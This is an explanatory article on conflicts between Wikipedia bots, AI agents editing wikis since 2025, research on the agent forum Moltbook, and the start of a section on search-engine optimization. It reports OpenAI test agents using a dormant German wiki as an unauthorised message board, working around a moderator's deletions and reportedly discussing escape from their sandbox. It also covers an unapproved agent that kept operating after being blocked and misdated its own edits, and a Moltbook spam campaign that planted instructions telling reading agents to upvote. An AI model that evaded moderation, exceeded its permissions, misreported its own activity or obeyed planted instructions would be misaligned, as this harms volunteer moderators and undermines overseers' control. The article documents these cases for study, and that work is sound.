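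Their preferred estimate is that 0.5% of bot-bot reverts were part of a conflict. Such reverts made up 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles, so only about 25 to 50 of every million of those edits were part of a conflict. Even at 4%, the figure would be 200 to 400.

The table also shows that the result depends heavily on how reverts are classified. Judged only by timing and repetition, 5.5% of the reverts look like possible fights. Most of the drop to 0.5% comes from treating all work on redirects and language links as harmless. The samples could confirm that an edit was link work, but two link bots may still have followed different rules. Tsvetkova and colleagues suspected this, pointing to naming conventions that varied between editions. Some of the edits counted as harmless could therefore be real conflict. The filter would also miss fights with more than 180 days between reverts.

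Even so, Geiger and Halfaker make the stronger argument, because they looked at what the edits did. A count of exact reverts includes many harmless edits and can miss real conflicts. If a person changes another paragraph before one bot undoes the other's edit, the page no longer matches any earlier version, so the count misses the revert.

Later work has mostly supported them. Zheng and colleagues accept their interpretation. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* (Newcomb and Mangane, 2021), a small study of four bots on English Wikipedia, found malfunctions but no conflict between bots. It also found one dispute between a bot and people, in which Cyberbot I kept undoing changes to a page until someone moved the page out of its reach. However, Yasseri, a co-author of the 2017 study, still writes in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) that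 bots can contribute to persistent conflicts with one another.

The sharp fall in bot-bot reverts after 2013 is weaker evidence of declining conflict than it appears, because the 2013 peak came at least partly from a planned clean-up. On the English edition, bot-bot reverts in articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016, almost the same as in 2010. In 2013, with the community's approval, a bot called Addbot was removing language links that Wikidata had made redundant. Each removal could count as a revert of the bot that had maintained the links.

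### How two bots got stuck

Geiger and Halfaker did find real fights. One began in April 2010 between Mathbot, which maintained alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and FrescoBot, which tidied up the code for links. In Wikipedia's code, a link can specify both the page it leads to and the words that readers see. If the two are identical, writing the name once is enough. The fight went like this:

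1. Mathbot added an entry for the philosopher Xenocrates to a list, writing the name twice in the link.
2. On its next visit, a month or two later, FrescoBot found the repetition and removed it.
3. At its next daily update, Mathbot rebuilt the entry according to its own rule and put the repetition back.
4. FrescoBot removed it again on its following visit, and the cycle continued.
5. In October 2012, after 41 reverts, someone raised the problem on a discussion page and the developer fixed it.

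Each bot did what its programmer had intended, and neither was programmed to notice that it had made the same change before. The developers had no real disagreement. Both forms of the link looked the same to readers, which may help explain why the fight lasted two and a half years.

A fight caused by a bug was much faster. In July 2016, Cyberbot II was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links had stopped working, but a bug made it delete parts of the references instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the missing parts, and Cyberbot II deleted them again. The bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. When editors complained, Cyberbot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

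Out-of-date instructions can have the same effect. In August 2009, editors decided to rename a category of Super Nintendo games. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to change the page that RussBot relied on, so RussBot moved them back. RussBot's developer noticed and corrected the page.

A case in which the programmers disagreed took much longer to settle. Mathbot's lists also linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a term. Editors working on mathematics found this useful, but Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged it, and other bots kept replacing the links. Mathbot's developer wanted those bots to make an exception, while their operators wanted the lists moved out of the main encyclopedia. Dozens of people joined the debate, which lasted two months and ran to 17,500 words. In the end, Mathbot kept public lists that followed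 the guidelines and separate lists for the mathematics editors.

Fixing the bugs and outdated instructions was enough to resolve those conflicts, because everyone agreed on what the bots should do. In the argument over Mathbot's links, people had to decide whose purpose the page should serve before a change to the code could settle the matter. The number of reverts is a poor measure of how much volunteer time a dispute takes, since one with few reverts can still take a great deal.

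### What the low rate depends on

Wikipedia's bot operators had little reason to fight. In the lamp sellers' game, each seller profits from making things worse for the others. But FrescoBot's operator didn't earn anything from the shorter link or lose anything when Mathbot changed it back. The low rate of conflict therefore shows that accidental clashes were rare among volunteers who mostly wanted the same encyclopedia. It is much weaker evidence about operators who profit when their version of a page survives.

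The bots were also few and easy to identify. The English edition's network of reverts contained 319 bots and more than four million human accounts. An editor who saw a problem could find the bot's operator, who had to respond or risk losing approval. Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every bot conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. Without a named operator, the person who noticed Mathbot's loop would have had nobody to ask for a correction. An administrator could still have blocked the account, but an operator who didn't answer to the community could have opened another.

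The approval process may have contributed to the low rate, but neither study can show how much. Neither compared Wikipedia with a similar site that let bots in freely, and even small editions without their own approval group relied on a stricter global process. The bots' narrow tasks and their operators' shared aims may have mattered just as much.

Tsvetkova and colleagues also warned against generalising from Wikipedia, because its bots are vetted and monitored, unlike bots that pose as people on social media. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that editors now also face a growing problem with content from AI agents, so even on Wikipedia, vetting and monitoring no longer cover all automated editing.

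## What have AI agents done to wikis since 2025?

AI-written text on Wikipedia can come from a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer or from an agent that edits by itself. The text alone rarely shows which, so the available measurements include both.

### How much text, and what the rules allow

*The rise of AI generated content in Wikipedia*, a 2024 study from Princeton University, ran AI-text detectors on about 3,000 articles created in August 2024. The detectors were set to flag only 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5, the generation of models that led to ChatGPT. They flagged over 5% of the new English articles and smaller shares of those in German, French and Italian. If the 1% error rate held for the new articles, about one in five of the English flags was a mistake. The flagged articles were typically lower in quality, and many promoted their author's interests or took one side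 of a controversy.

Detectors also miss AI text. *WETBench* (2025), a test of eight detectors on Wikipedia material, found that text a model writes for a specific editing task is more like human writing than text it writes from only a topic. Measured shares of AI text may therefore be too low, especially for changes to existing articles. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimated the impact of language models at about 1% in certain categories of articles.

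Checking this material takes far longer than producing it. Wiki Education, a nonprofit whose programmes bring students and others to Wikipedia as editors, ran a detector called Pangram on the 3,078 new articles its participants had written since 2022. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%), none from before ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 reviewing the flagged articles. Much of the AI text the organisation has examined made claims that its cited sources did not support.

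In August 2025, English Wikipedia began letting editors nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion. This skips the usual discussion, which can last a week. The rule targets careless text, such as a leftover chatbot greeting or citations to sources that don't exist. During the debate over the rule, one volunteer who reviews drafts described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer group that cleans up AI text, supported faster deletion but called it a "band-aid".

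On 20 March 2026 English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. The earlier guideline had prohibited only using them to write new articles from scratch (Reporters' Lab, 2026). Editors approved the ban by 40 votes to 2, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, was thinking of agents as well as people, and said that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day."

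The ban has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know that language well enough to check the result. Editors who suspect a colleague of breaking the ban need more evidence than style, because some people write like a chatbot. Under the guideline, as quoted in techyes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban*, they should consider whether the text meets the site's content policies and look at the person's recent edits. This protects innocent editors but requires someone to check the sources.

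There is some evidence that guidance works when an organisation knows who the writers are. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reports that the share of its participants' work flagged by Pangram has fallen each term since it began intervening in mid-2025, though some of the fall could come from AI text that Pangram no longer recognises. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste text containing hidden traces of a major chatbot. An agent that edits directly through the site's programming interface would not see the warning.

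### An agent called TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several, including "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the most detailed account of the case, calls "Long Bets" a competent summary that could pass a casual review. Volunteers who check new articles still recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

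The account then disclosed that it was an AI agent. It ran on Claude, Anthropic's model, through OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. An administrator blocked it for running an unapproved bot. The wider ban on generated text came two weeks later, but editors had been debating AI agents since mid-February, so this agent did not cause the ban either.

Meanwhile, another editor had posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Less than a week later, the administrator asked on the account's talk page what the account had been for. A talk page is a user's public discussion page, which a blocked account can usually still edit. The agent answered at length and named the person who it said was running it. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect, and the agent wrote a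 complaint about that editor, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. Because it was blocked, it asked uninvolved editors to file the complaint formally. It then lost access to its talk page too.

After it was blocked, the agent published *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) on its own blog. It accepted the block as fair but objected to editors' questions about who controlled it. The post doesn't mention the complaint the agent had filed. The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, where another AI agent offered advice.

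Reports of an AI agent protesting against censorship made it sound more independent than it was. Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the news site 404 Media, reports that Jacobs had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. By the agent's account, it picked the articles and Jacobs did not review the edits before they went live. But Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) reports that Jacobs said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. An editor who searched the project's public code history found signs that Jacobs had changed the agent's code between the two attempts to stop it, which would mean that a person helped keep it running after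 the block.

The agent's own statements are weak evidence about any of this. Gizmodo quotes it as claiming that it had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the same week as the flag.

The articles themselves did little damage. Most of the harm was the time editors spent working out what they were dealing with, and much of that time went on finding a person responsible for the agent. Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot's account to name its operator before the bot starts. Here the agent gave a name that editors could not easily confirm, and Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' real identities.

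TomWikiAssist admitted to being an agent when challenged. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was adding AI-written text to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It stopped without arguing, and an administrator blocked it. Some editors believe the rule on "bot-like editing" already covers such accounts. Others reply that the rule was meant for bots that edit very fast, and that an AI agent can easily edit at a human pace.

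### Thousands of posts on an old German wiki

DSEWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, but it had almost no active editors by 2026. From late May to early July, agents that OpenAI was testing used it to send each other messages, although they were not meant to write there. These dates come from the programmer Simon Willison's summary of the report by the researchers who discovered the activity.

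| Date in 2026 | Events on DSEWiki |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and clears them away |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits in the following week |
| 19 June | Agents start making spare copies of pages that a moderator may delete |
| 22 June | Activity stops |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits on another topic |

Reports give different totals because they count different things. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, roughly 17,000 of them suspected agent edits on DSEWiki. News reports that mention "more than 15,000" are describing DSEWiki alone. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts appeared under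 about 3,700 names the agents had chosen for themselves. That is about five posts per name, but we can't infer the number of agents from this because one agent can use several names.

At the peak, the wiki received more than one edit a minute, day and night, for a week. A moderator who spent ten seconds on each edit would have needed 36 hours to review them all. On a busy site, this might have set off alarms or brought in more volunteers. A dormant wiki has few people to notice or help, so it is probably easier to flood and harder to repair.

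Deleting pages did not solve the problem, because the agents adapted. The moderator was removing pages in alphabetical order, so agents made copies with names beginning "ZZZ" and posted notices telling others where to look. Each round of deletions could therefore add pages to the wiki. Mathbot and FrescoBot, by contrast, never detected that anything was undoing their work.

According to Nolan, the activity stopped soon after visitors with known links to OpenAI viewed the wiki. The researchers infer that OpenAI employees discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, the operator stopped the agents within days, after the moderator had been unable to do so for nearly three weeks.

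The public found out only in September. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, told Reuters they had come across the posts in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had appropriated wiki sites as message boards and said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It called the episode misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases and promised to publish a framework. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

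Volunteers soon found similar posts elsewhere, with likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One was a wiki for a high school chemistry class, where Fortune (2026) reports close to 30 edits. Most of the finds were this small or smaller, and none of the others compared with DSEWiki in scale. Many had not been independently confirmed, and most had not been traced to any company. Still, a teacher who runs a class wiki alone would have to check every page after even 30 unexplained edits.

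### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

These reports led the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, to search its records for AI agents, especially OpenAI's. It published the results on 5 October 2026 in a statement by Selena Deckelmann, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length. The foundation said it believed OpenAI operated the agents it had found.

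Almost all of their edits were tests in "sandboxes", which are areas set aside for practice, and none appeared on pages that general readers would see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation considered these potentially malicious. Nobody had requested the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking service that the foundation hosts. Other agents wrote notes there about their tasks, but the foundation found no evidence that they had used the notes to coordinate, or that anyone had compromised its systems or data. These findings differ sharply from those on DSEWiki.

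The agents may have done more damage by reading wikis than by writing to them. They made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata, the shared database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, the media library. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets researchers and software developers search that database. The service had a partial outage in May, in which half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation said only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed".

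Reading does not use up an article, but a server can answer only so many queries at once. When one party's agents fill that capacity, other people get slow answers or none. Even before these incidents, the foundation reported in 2025 that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024.

Much of the work was finding out whose agents caused the traffic. Automated visitors often identify themselves with a label, but anyone can copy one. Giuseppe Lavagetto, an engineer at the foundation, had warned in 2025 that most of the traffic labelled as coming from the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta did not come from those companies (The Signpost, 2025). The foundation still says only that it believes OpenAI played a role. The case is firmer for DSEWiki, where OpenAI has confirmed the activity.

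OpenAI did not respond when the news site The Record asked for comment on the foundation's findings, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. On the day of the foundation's statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the technology's benefits made it worth accepting "some bad things happening". Greig does not say whether the question concerned Wikimedia. The foundation complained that the burden of AI companies' failures was "falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations".

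### A cost to the host, without a fight between agents

The agents on DSEWiki helped one another rather than competing. They shared answers and tips, and left directions to the spare copies when pages disappeared. In the terms of Hammond and colleagues' survey, this is closer to collusion than to conflict, because the agents cooperated in a way that harmed outsiders. The outsiders here were the wiki's moderators, who had no part in OpenAI's tests and got nothing from them.

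OpenAI ran all the agents on DSEWiki but did not own the wiki, so having a single operator did not protect the site, as single ownership would keep the lamp sellers honest. Crowding also didn't limit the agents' posting, although it would limit a company that controlled all the spam on a forum. The agents were writing for other agents, and each useful post could help any number of them.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it costs more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of its records for unintended agent activity. This expense came after the damage and covers OpenAI's own review, not the hours that moderators spent deleting pages. It may still give the company a reason to prevent the next case.

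TomWikiAssist's case was a conflict between an agent and people rather than between agents. The editors wanted unapproved AI text off the site, and the operator thought the encyclopedia was missing important subjects that the agent could cover. The case resembles the accidental loops between bots less than it resembles the dispute over Mathbot's lists, where the programmers disagreed about what the pages were for.

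None of these cases documents a sustained edit war between AI agents of different operators, but this is only modest evidence that such wars are rare. Geiger and Halfaker could study fights between bots because the bots had registered accounts and left standard edit summaries. Two undisclosed AI agents arguing over an article would look like two people, and a search for exact reverts would miss their dispute if they reworded each other's text instead of restoring an old version. Operators could have a motive for such a war, since a company and its critics want different things from the same article. Wikipedia's editors have also quickly blocked the agents they recognised, which leaves little time for two of them to meet on the same page.

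## What happened on a forum built for AI agents?

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents are supposed to do all the posting, commenting and voting while people only watch. Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026, and it is the largest real-world case of agents from many operators sharing one space. It copies Reddit's design. Agents post and comment in topic communities called submolts, and vote posts and comments up or down. Votes add to an author's reputation score, called karma, and the feed can rank posts by votes.

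Ranking posts by votes is meant to keep useful ones from getting lost, as happened in the earlier forum example. Moltbook ranked posts by votes from the start, but this did very little to separate good posts from bad.

### How agents join

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, the program that also ran TomWikiAssist. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how an agent gets onto the site:

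1. The operator installs a file of instructions from Moltbook.
2. The agent registers with a single request, and the operator confirms it by email and with a post on X.
3. The agent adds Moltbook to its "heartbeat", a list of chores that it runs through at regular intervals.
4. At each heartbeat, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

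The interval was about four hours until 5 February, when Moltbook cut it to 30 minutes. The site does not pay participants, though some operators used it to promote or create cryptocurrency. Operators can also post with a simple script instead of an agent, so it is hard to know whether a study of Moltbook has measured the behaviour of agents or of their operators.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed on 10 March to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta's AI division. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*, Meta praised the site's "always-on directory" of agents.

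The site is still running, but its count of registered agents is a misleading measure of activity. By June it reported 2.9 million. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that only about 185,000 agents had posted or commented by 6 October.

### The studies

Researchers began copying the site's public data within days. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from those that people were steering. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs searched for harmful posts. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, when users had just become able to create communities.

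| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Active accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 6,159 |
| Li | 27 January – 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 55,932 |
| *When Agents Talk* | 28 January – 13 February | 228,684 | – | 39,500 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January – 9 March | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | 120,852 |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 January – 31 July | 3.3 million | 17.7 million | 183,565 |
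| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January – 6 October | 4.2 million | 19.6 million | 184,909 |

The samples overlap, so agreement between these studies does not independently confirm their findings. Li's sample also includes only 11.6% of the comments posted in the period, chosen partly because they came from busy threads.

### Many comments, few conversations

In the first days, 34.1% of all messages were exact duplicates of another message. Holtz traced 16.1% of messages to seven templates, two of which advertised a Trump-themed cryptocurrency. Nearly every post got a comment, typically within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments got no reply.

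Even that first comment soon became less common. Over the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, only 40.4% of posts received one. The share fell from 90.1% to 32.0% around the time Moltbook shortened the heartbeat. Posts increased faster than comments, even though more frequent visits gave agents more chances to comment. This is the same crowding as in the forum example. The site was also growing quickly that week, so the shorter interval may not be the only cause.

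In 91.4% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented. A language model trained on human debates classified 64.6% of comments as having no argumentative connection to the posts they answered, and only 0.01% as disagreeing. The model may miss some kinds of disagreement, but the true rate would have to be hundreds of times higher for Moltbook to look argumentative.

### Votes without much judgement

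Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3.2 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on posts, so downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes, compared with typically 10–20% on Reddit. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes, and 97.3% had no upvotes.

The top 1% of agents received 43.5% of the upvotes. For karma, the paper gives a Gini coefficient of 0.935 in some places and 0.966 in others, where 0 means that every agent has the same amount and 1 means that one agent has it all. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 but only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so those four could explain at most 31,432 of its karma. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts got their karma through something other than ordinary participation, but they don't establish how.

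They also argue that votes carried no information about quality, because a post's length and its use of links barely predicted its upvotes. This is weak evidence, since a long post can be bad. Li had a language model rate how natural posts sounded. Posts on topics suggested by Moltbook's instructions scored 4.71 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for the rest. The posts on suggested topics were also much less promotional and averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the others. Votes therefore seem to have followed quality to some extent, at least in the first two weeks.

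Voters almost never downvoted anything. The ten accounts that posted the most harmful material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, a ratio of 368 to 1, compared with about 196 to 1 for the whole site. One of the ten, which posted almost nothing but harmful material, received 165 of the 218 downvotes, but another account with nearly as bad a record received none.

### How much was spam or harmful?

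Even within Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the share of spam depends heavily on the definition. The site's spam flag marked 10.0% of posts and 1.1% of comments. Their own classifier, which counted only repeated test posts and flooding, labeled 1.6% of a filtered set of posts and comments as spam. But 64.1% of posts in the largest submolt, m/general, were short automated commands to create units of a crypto token, and these made up about two-fifths of all posts on the site. Like links planted for search engines, these commands presumably work even if nobody reads them.

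Two studies sorted harmful content into almost the same categories. "Toxic" covers harassment and hate speech. "Manipulative" covers pressure such as fear appeals, flattery and demands for obedience. "Malicious" covers scams, password theft and similar abuse.

| Category | *When Agents Talk*, posts | Zerhoudi and colleagues, posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 12.9% | 17.3% |
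| Malicious | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| All harmful | 18.3% | 27.6% |

Most of both totals comes from the manipulative category, which is the least reliable. The 10a Labs researchers warn that their classifier probably labels too many posts as manipulative. Without that category, the totals fall to about 5% and 10%. The 1.5% is the most reliable figure in the table, because a cybersecurity specialist checked the posts that 10a Labs classified as malicious. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled each item by its similarity to examples, which rated only 0.22% of political messages as safe. I would be surprised if that were true of any forum, and the method may partly be detecting topics rather than safety.

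### Two accounts and 7,179 posts

*When Agents Talk* also profiles two spam campaigns from 31 January, both using the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The researchers think one person probably controlled both accounts.

The first campaign offered "Karma for Karma" and called for "No more humans". It began with a single post at 04:24 UTC, apparently a test. It then produced 199 posts in one minute at 15:49 and 4,999 in one minute at 16:06. A few later posts brought the total to 5,295.

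The second began at 16:33 with the greeting "Hello all! happy to be here". Its 1,884 posts, sent in bursts until 20:08, contained text disguised as system instructions that told any agent reading them to upvote and follow. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to make a model obey commands hidden in text it reads. The study didn't measure how many agents obeyed.

Together the campaigns made up 3.1% of all posts in the 17-day sample. If the classifier counted them all as harmful, two accounts produced about a sixth of the harmful posts. Moltbook had no test for new posts at the time. In February it added a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a person, but a script can pass the puzzle to a model and send back the answer.

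### Why nothing corrected the ranking

A bad post drops in the rankings only if agents read it, judge it and vote against it. On Moltbook, posting took one step of an automated checklist, while reading critically, like checking claims elsewhere, used the operator's resources and mostly helped others. Di Ciocco and colleagues report that three-quarters of active accounts had posted but never commented, compared with 59% on early Reddit. An account that never comments may still read posts, but it leaves no sign of doing so.

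The ranking could then have reinforced its own mistakes. Zerhoudi and colleagues' best predictor of upvotes was the number of comments, with a correlation of 0.32. They suggest that early upvotes moved a post up the feed, where it attracted comments and more upvotes. Experiments on human sites have found evidence of this kind of feedback, but nobody has tested for it on Moltbook by randomising votes.

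A few very active accounts explain much of the comment volume, but they don't seem to explain all of the mess. Li found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments collected for the site's first days, and that they posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the gap was typically 12 seconds. Moltbook's instructions had set a limit of 100 comments per agent per day on 31 January, but the site evidently wasn't enforcing it against these four. A moderator could have stopped this flooding by banning them. But their share of comments dropped to 0.5% after that, and the tens of thousands of other agents still hardly ever downvoted anything.

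Shared templates explain the duplicate messages but not the voting. Holtz found that messages that weren't exact copies shared little wording, so the repetition came mostly from verbatim copying, probably by scripts, and not from many agents gradually converging on the same text. The instruction file spread some phrases, such as "my human", which appeared about 94 times per 1,000 messages. But only 2.5% of posts in Li's data matched the topics the file suggested, and those posts were better than the rest.

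The site's defaults are a more serious alternative explanation. Every posting example in the instruction files named m/general, and 63.4% of posts went there. The checklist included commenting from early on but added upvoting only around 1 March. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, a 2026 study of the site's first months, likewise attributes a decline in group discussion after the launch to the interaction design rather than the agents' limited abilities.

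Changes to the instructions give some evidence that the instructions affected agents' behavior. When Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. A ban on crypto promotion in m/general cut such posts from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. Those posts rebounded after 25 February, when the site relaxed its rules on following other agents and expanded its puzzle test.

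The results do not fully support Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that hard limits work and advice does not. The March checklist only advised agents not to post "just because it's been a while", yet posts fell by 48%. The same checklist made upvoting an explicit step, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the four days they could observe. They also had no comparison group, and the site was losing agents anyway.

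Defaults probably explain most of where and how often agents posted. This is compatible with the proposed mechanism, because operators who let their agents follow the site's checklist had given up the decision about what to check. The new steps told agents to upvote what they enjoyed. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no matching step for downvoting what was wrong.

### Were people behind the posts?

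All of this may be evidence about people rather than agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered. An exposed database let outsiders post as any agent. At the time of the sale, DW reported that critics believed people had written many of the posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues describe ownership differently. They found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all with exactly one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But the typical account had no followers, and 71.1% had neither a picture nor a description, so one person could have opened many of them.

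Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they like. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An account that posts every four hours has a CoV of 0. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between. The remaining 82% of all accounts had too few posts.

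Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, to the first accounts that posted about them. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous, and four of the themes showed signs of human origin.

The method has a serious flaw, because an agent doesn't have to post at every heartbeat. If it decides independently each time and posts with probability *p*, the CoV of its gaps is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at one heartbeat in ten therefore has a CoV of 0.95, and an agent would have to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats to count as autonomous. The change of interval on 5 February, in the middle of Li's sample, makes this worse. An agent that posted every four hours for 40 hours and then every half hour for another 40 would have a CoV of 1.24, so Li would class it as human-influenced even if no human had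 intervened.

Zerhoudi and colleagues interpreted irregular timing in the opposite way. Of the 100 most active accounts they tested, 99 had irregular timing, but about a quarter of the gaps between actions were under a second. They took these bursts as a sign of automation because people don't type that fast. Some of the difference arises because Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments, while Li used only posts. Neither method can distinguish an AI agent from a simple script.

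Li's main check was a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which operators had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as proof that people came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped after the restart because heartbeat agents returned before people did, which contradicts the first claim. Li also had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-run to test the labels against.

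If we accept the labels anyway, the regular accounts look better. Their posts covered technical, philosophical and social topics, while the irregular accounts' posts clustered in promotion and spam. Li describes autonomous interaction as shallow and one-sided, with 93.8% of comments replying directly to a post and only 1.09% of links between agents running both ways. But those figures cover the whole network, including accounts that Li considers human-influenced. We also can't tell from the timing of posts who cast the votes. Nobody has yet measured whether agents acting on their own judge posts any more critically.

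So Moltbook is poor evidence of what AI agents do spontaneously, but better evidence of how operators use a shared space when posting through agents takes almost no effort. Someone who scripts 5,000 posts a minute to raise their karma is harming other users for personal gain, whether or not a model wrote the text.

### After the launch

Participation has fallen steeply. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October, only a few tens of new agents joined in each day. The site still received roughly 10,000 posts a day, compared with a peak of nearly 149,000 in mid-February.

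Some of the patterns resemble those on human sites. The rate of new comments on a post falls roughly in proportion to its age, as on Twitter, and larger discussions contain some replies to replies. Voting still looks unusual, because a Reddit post with ten times as many comments tends to have about ten times as many upvotes, while a Moltbook post has about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested several explanations, including the author's reputation and the age of the post, and the gap remained.

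The communities showed little sign of becoming more useful as the crowd left. Di Ciocco and colleagues compared the average meaning of post titles in each submolt with the meaning of its name, and the two drifted further apart over the six months to July. Agents' exchanges also remained more one-sided than those on early Reddit. It is less clear whether spam has fallen, because De Marzo and colleagues left spam-flooded posts out of their growth figures. Comments have become scarcer. There were about eight per post in the first days, and the totals from the two longest studies imply about two per post in August and September.

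## What happens when every publisher writes for the search engine?

Votes did little to sort Moltbook's posts, partly because few agents judged what they voted on. A search engine does not need votes, because its ranker estimates how well each page fits a query. But publishers can see the results and rewrite their pages to rank higher, a practice called search engine optimization (SEO). The way a search engine ranks pages therefore affects which pages it later has to choose from.

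In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) distinguish "black hat" SEO, such as spam, from "white hat" SEO, which covers legitimate changes to a page. Most earlier research on manipulated rankings dealt with spam. They are concerned that white hat SEO can also make a collection of pages worse, even though each change is harmless and the search engine has no reason to penalize anyone.

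### The publishers' game

In the standard model, the players are publishers and each one's strategy is the page it writes. The ranker sets the rules, and the payoff is exposure. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, define the payoff of a publisher that writes about topic *k* as

payoff = *D*(*k*) × probability of coming first

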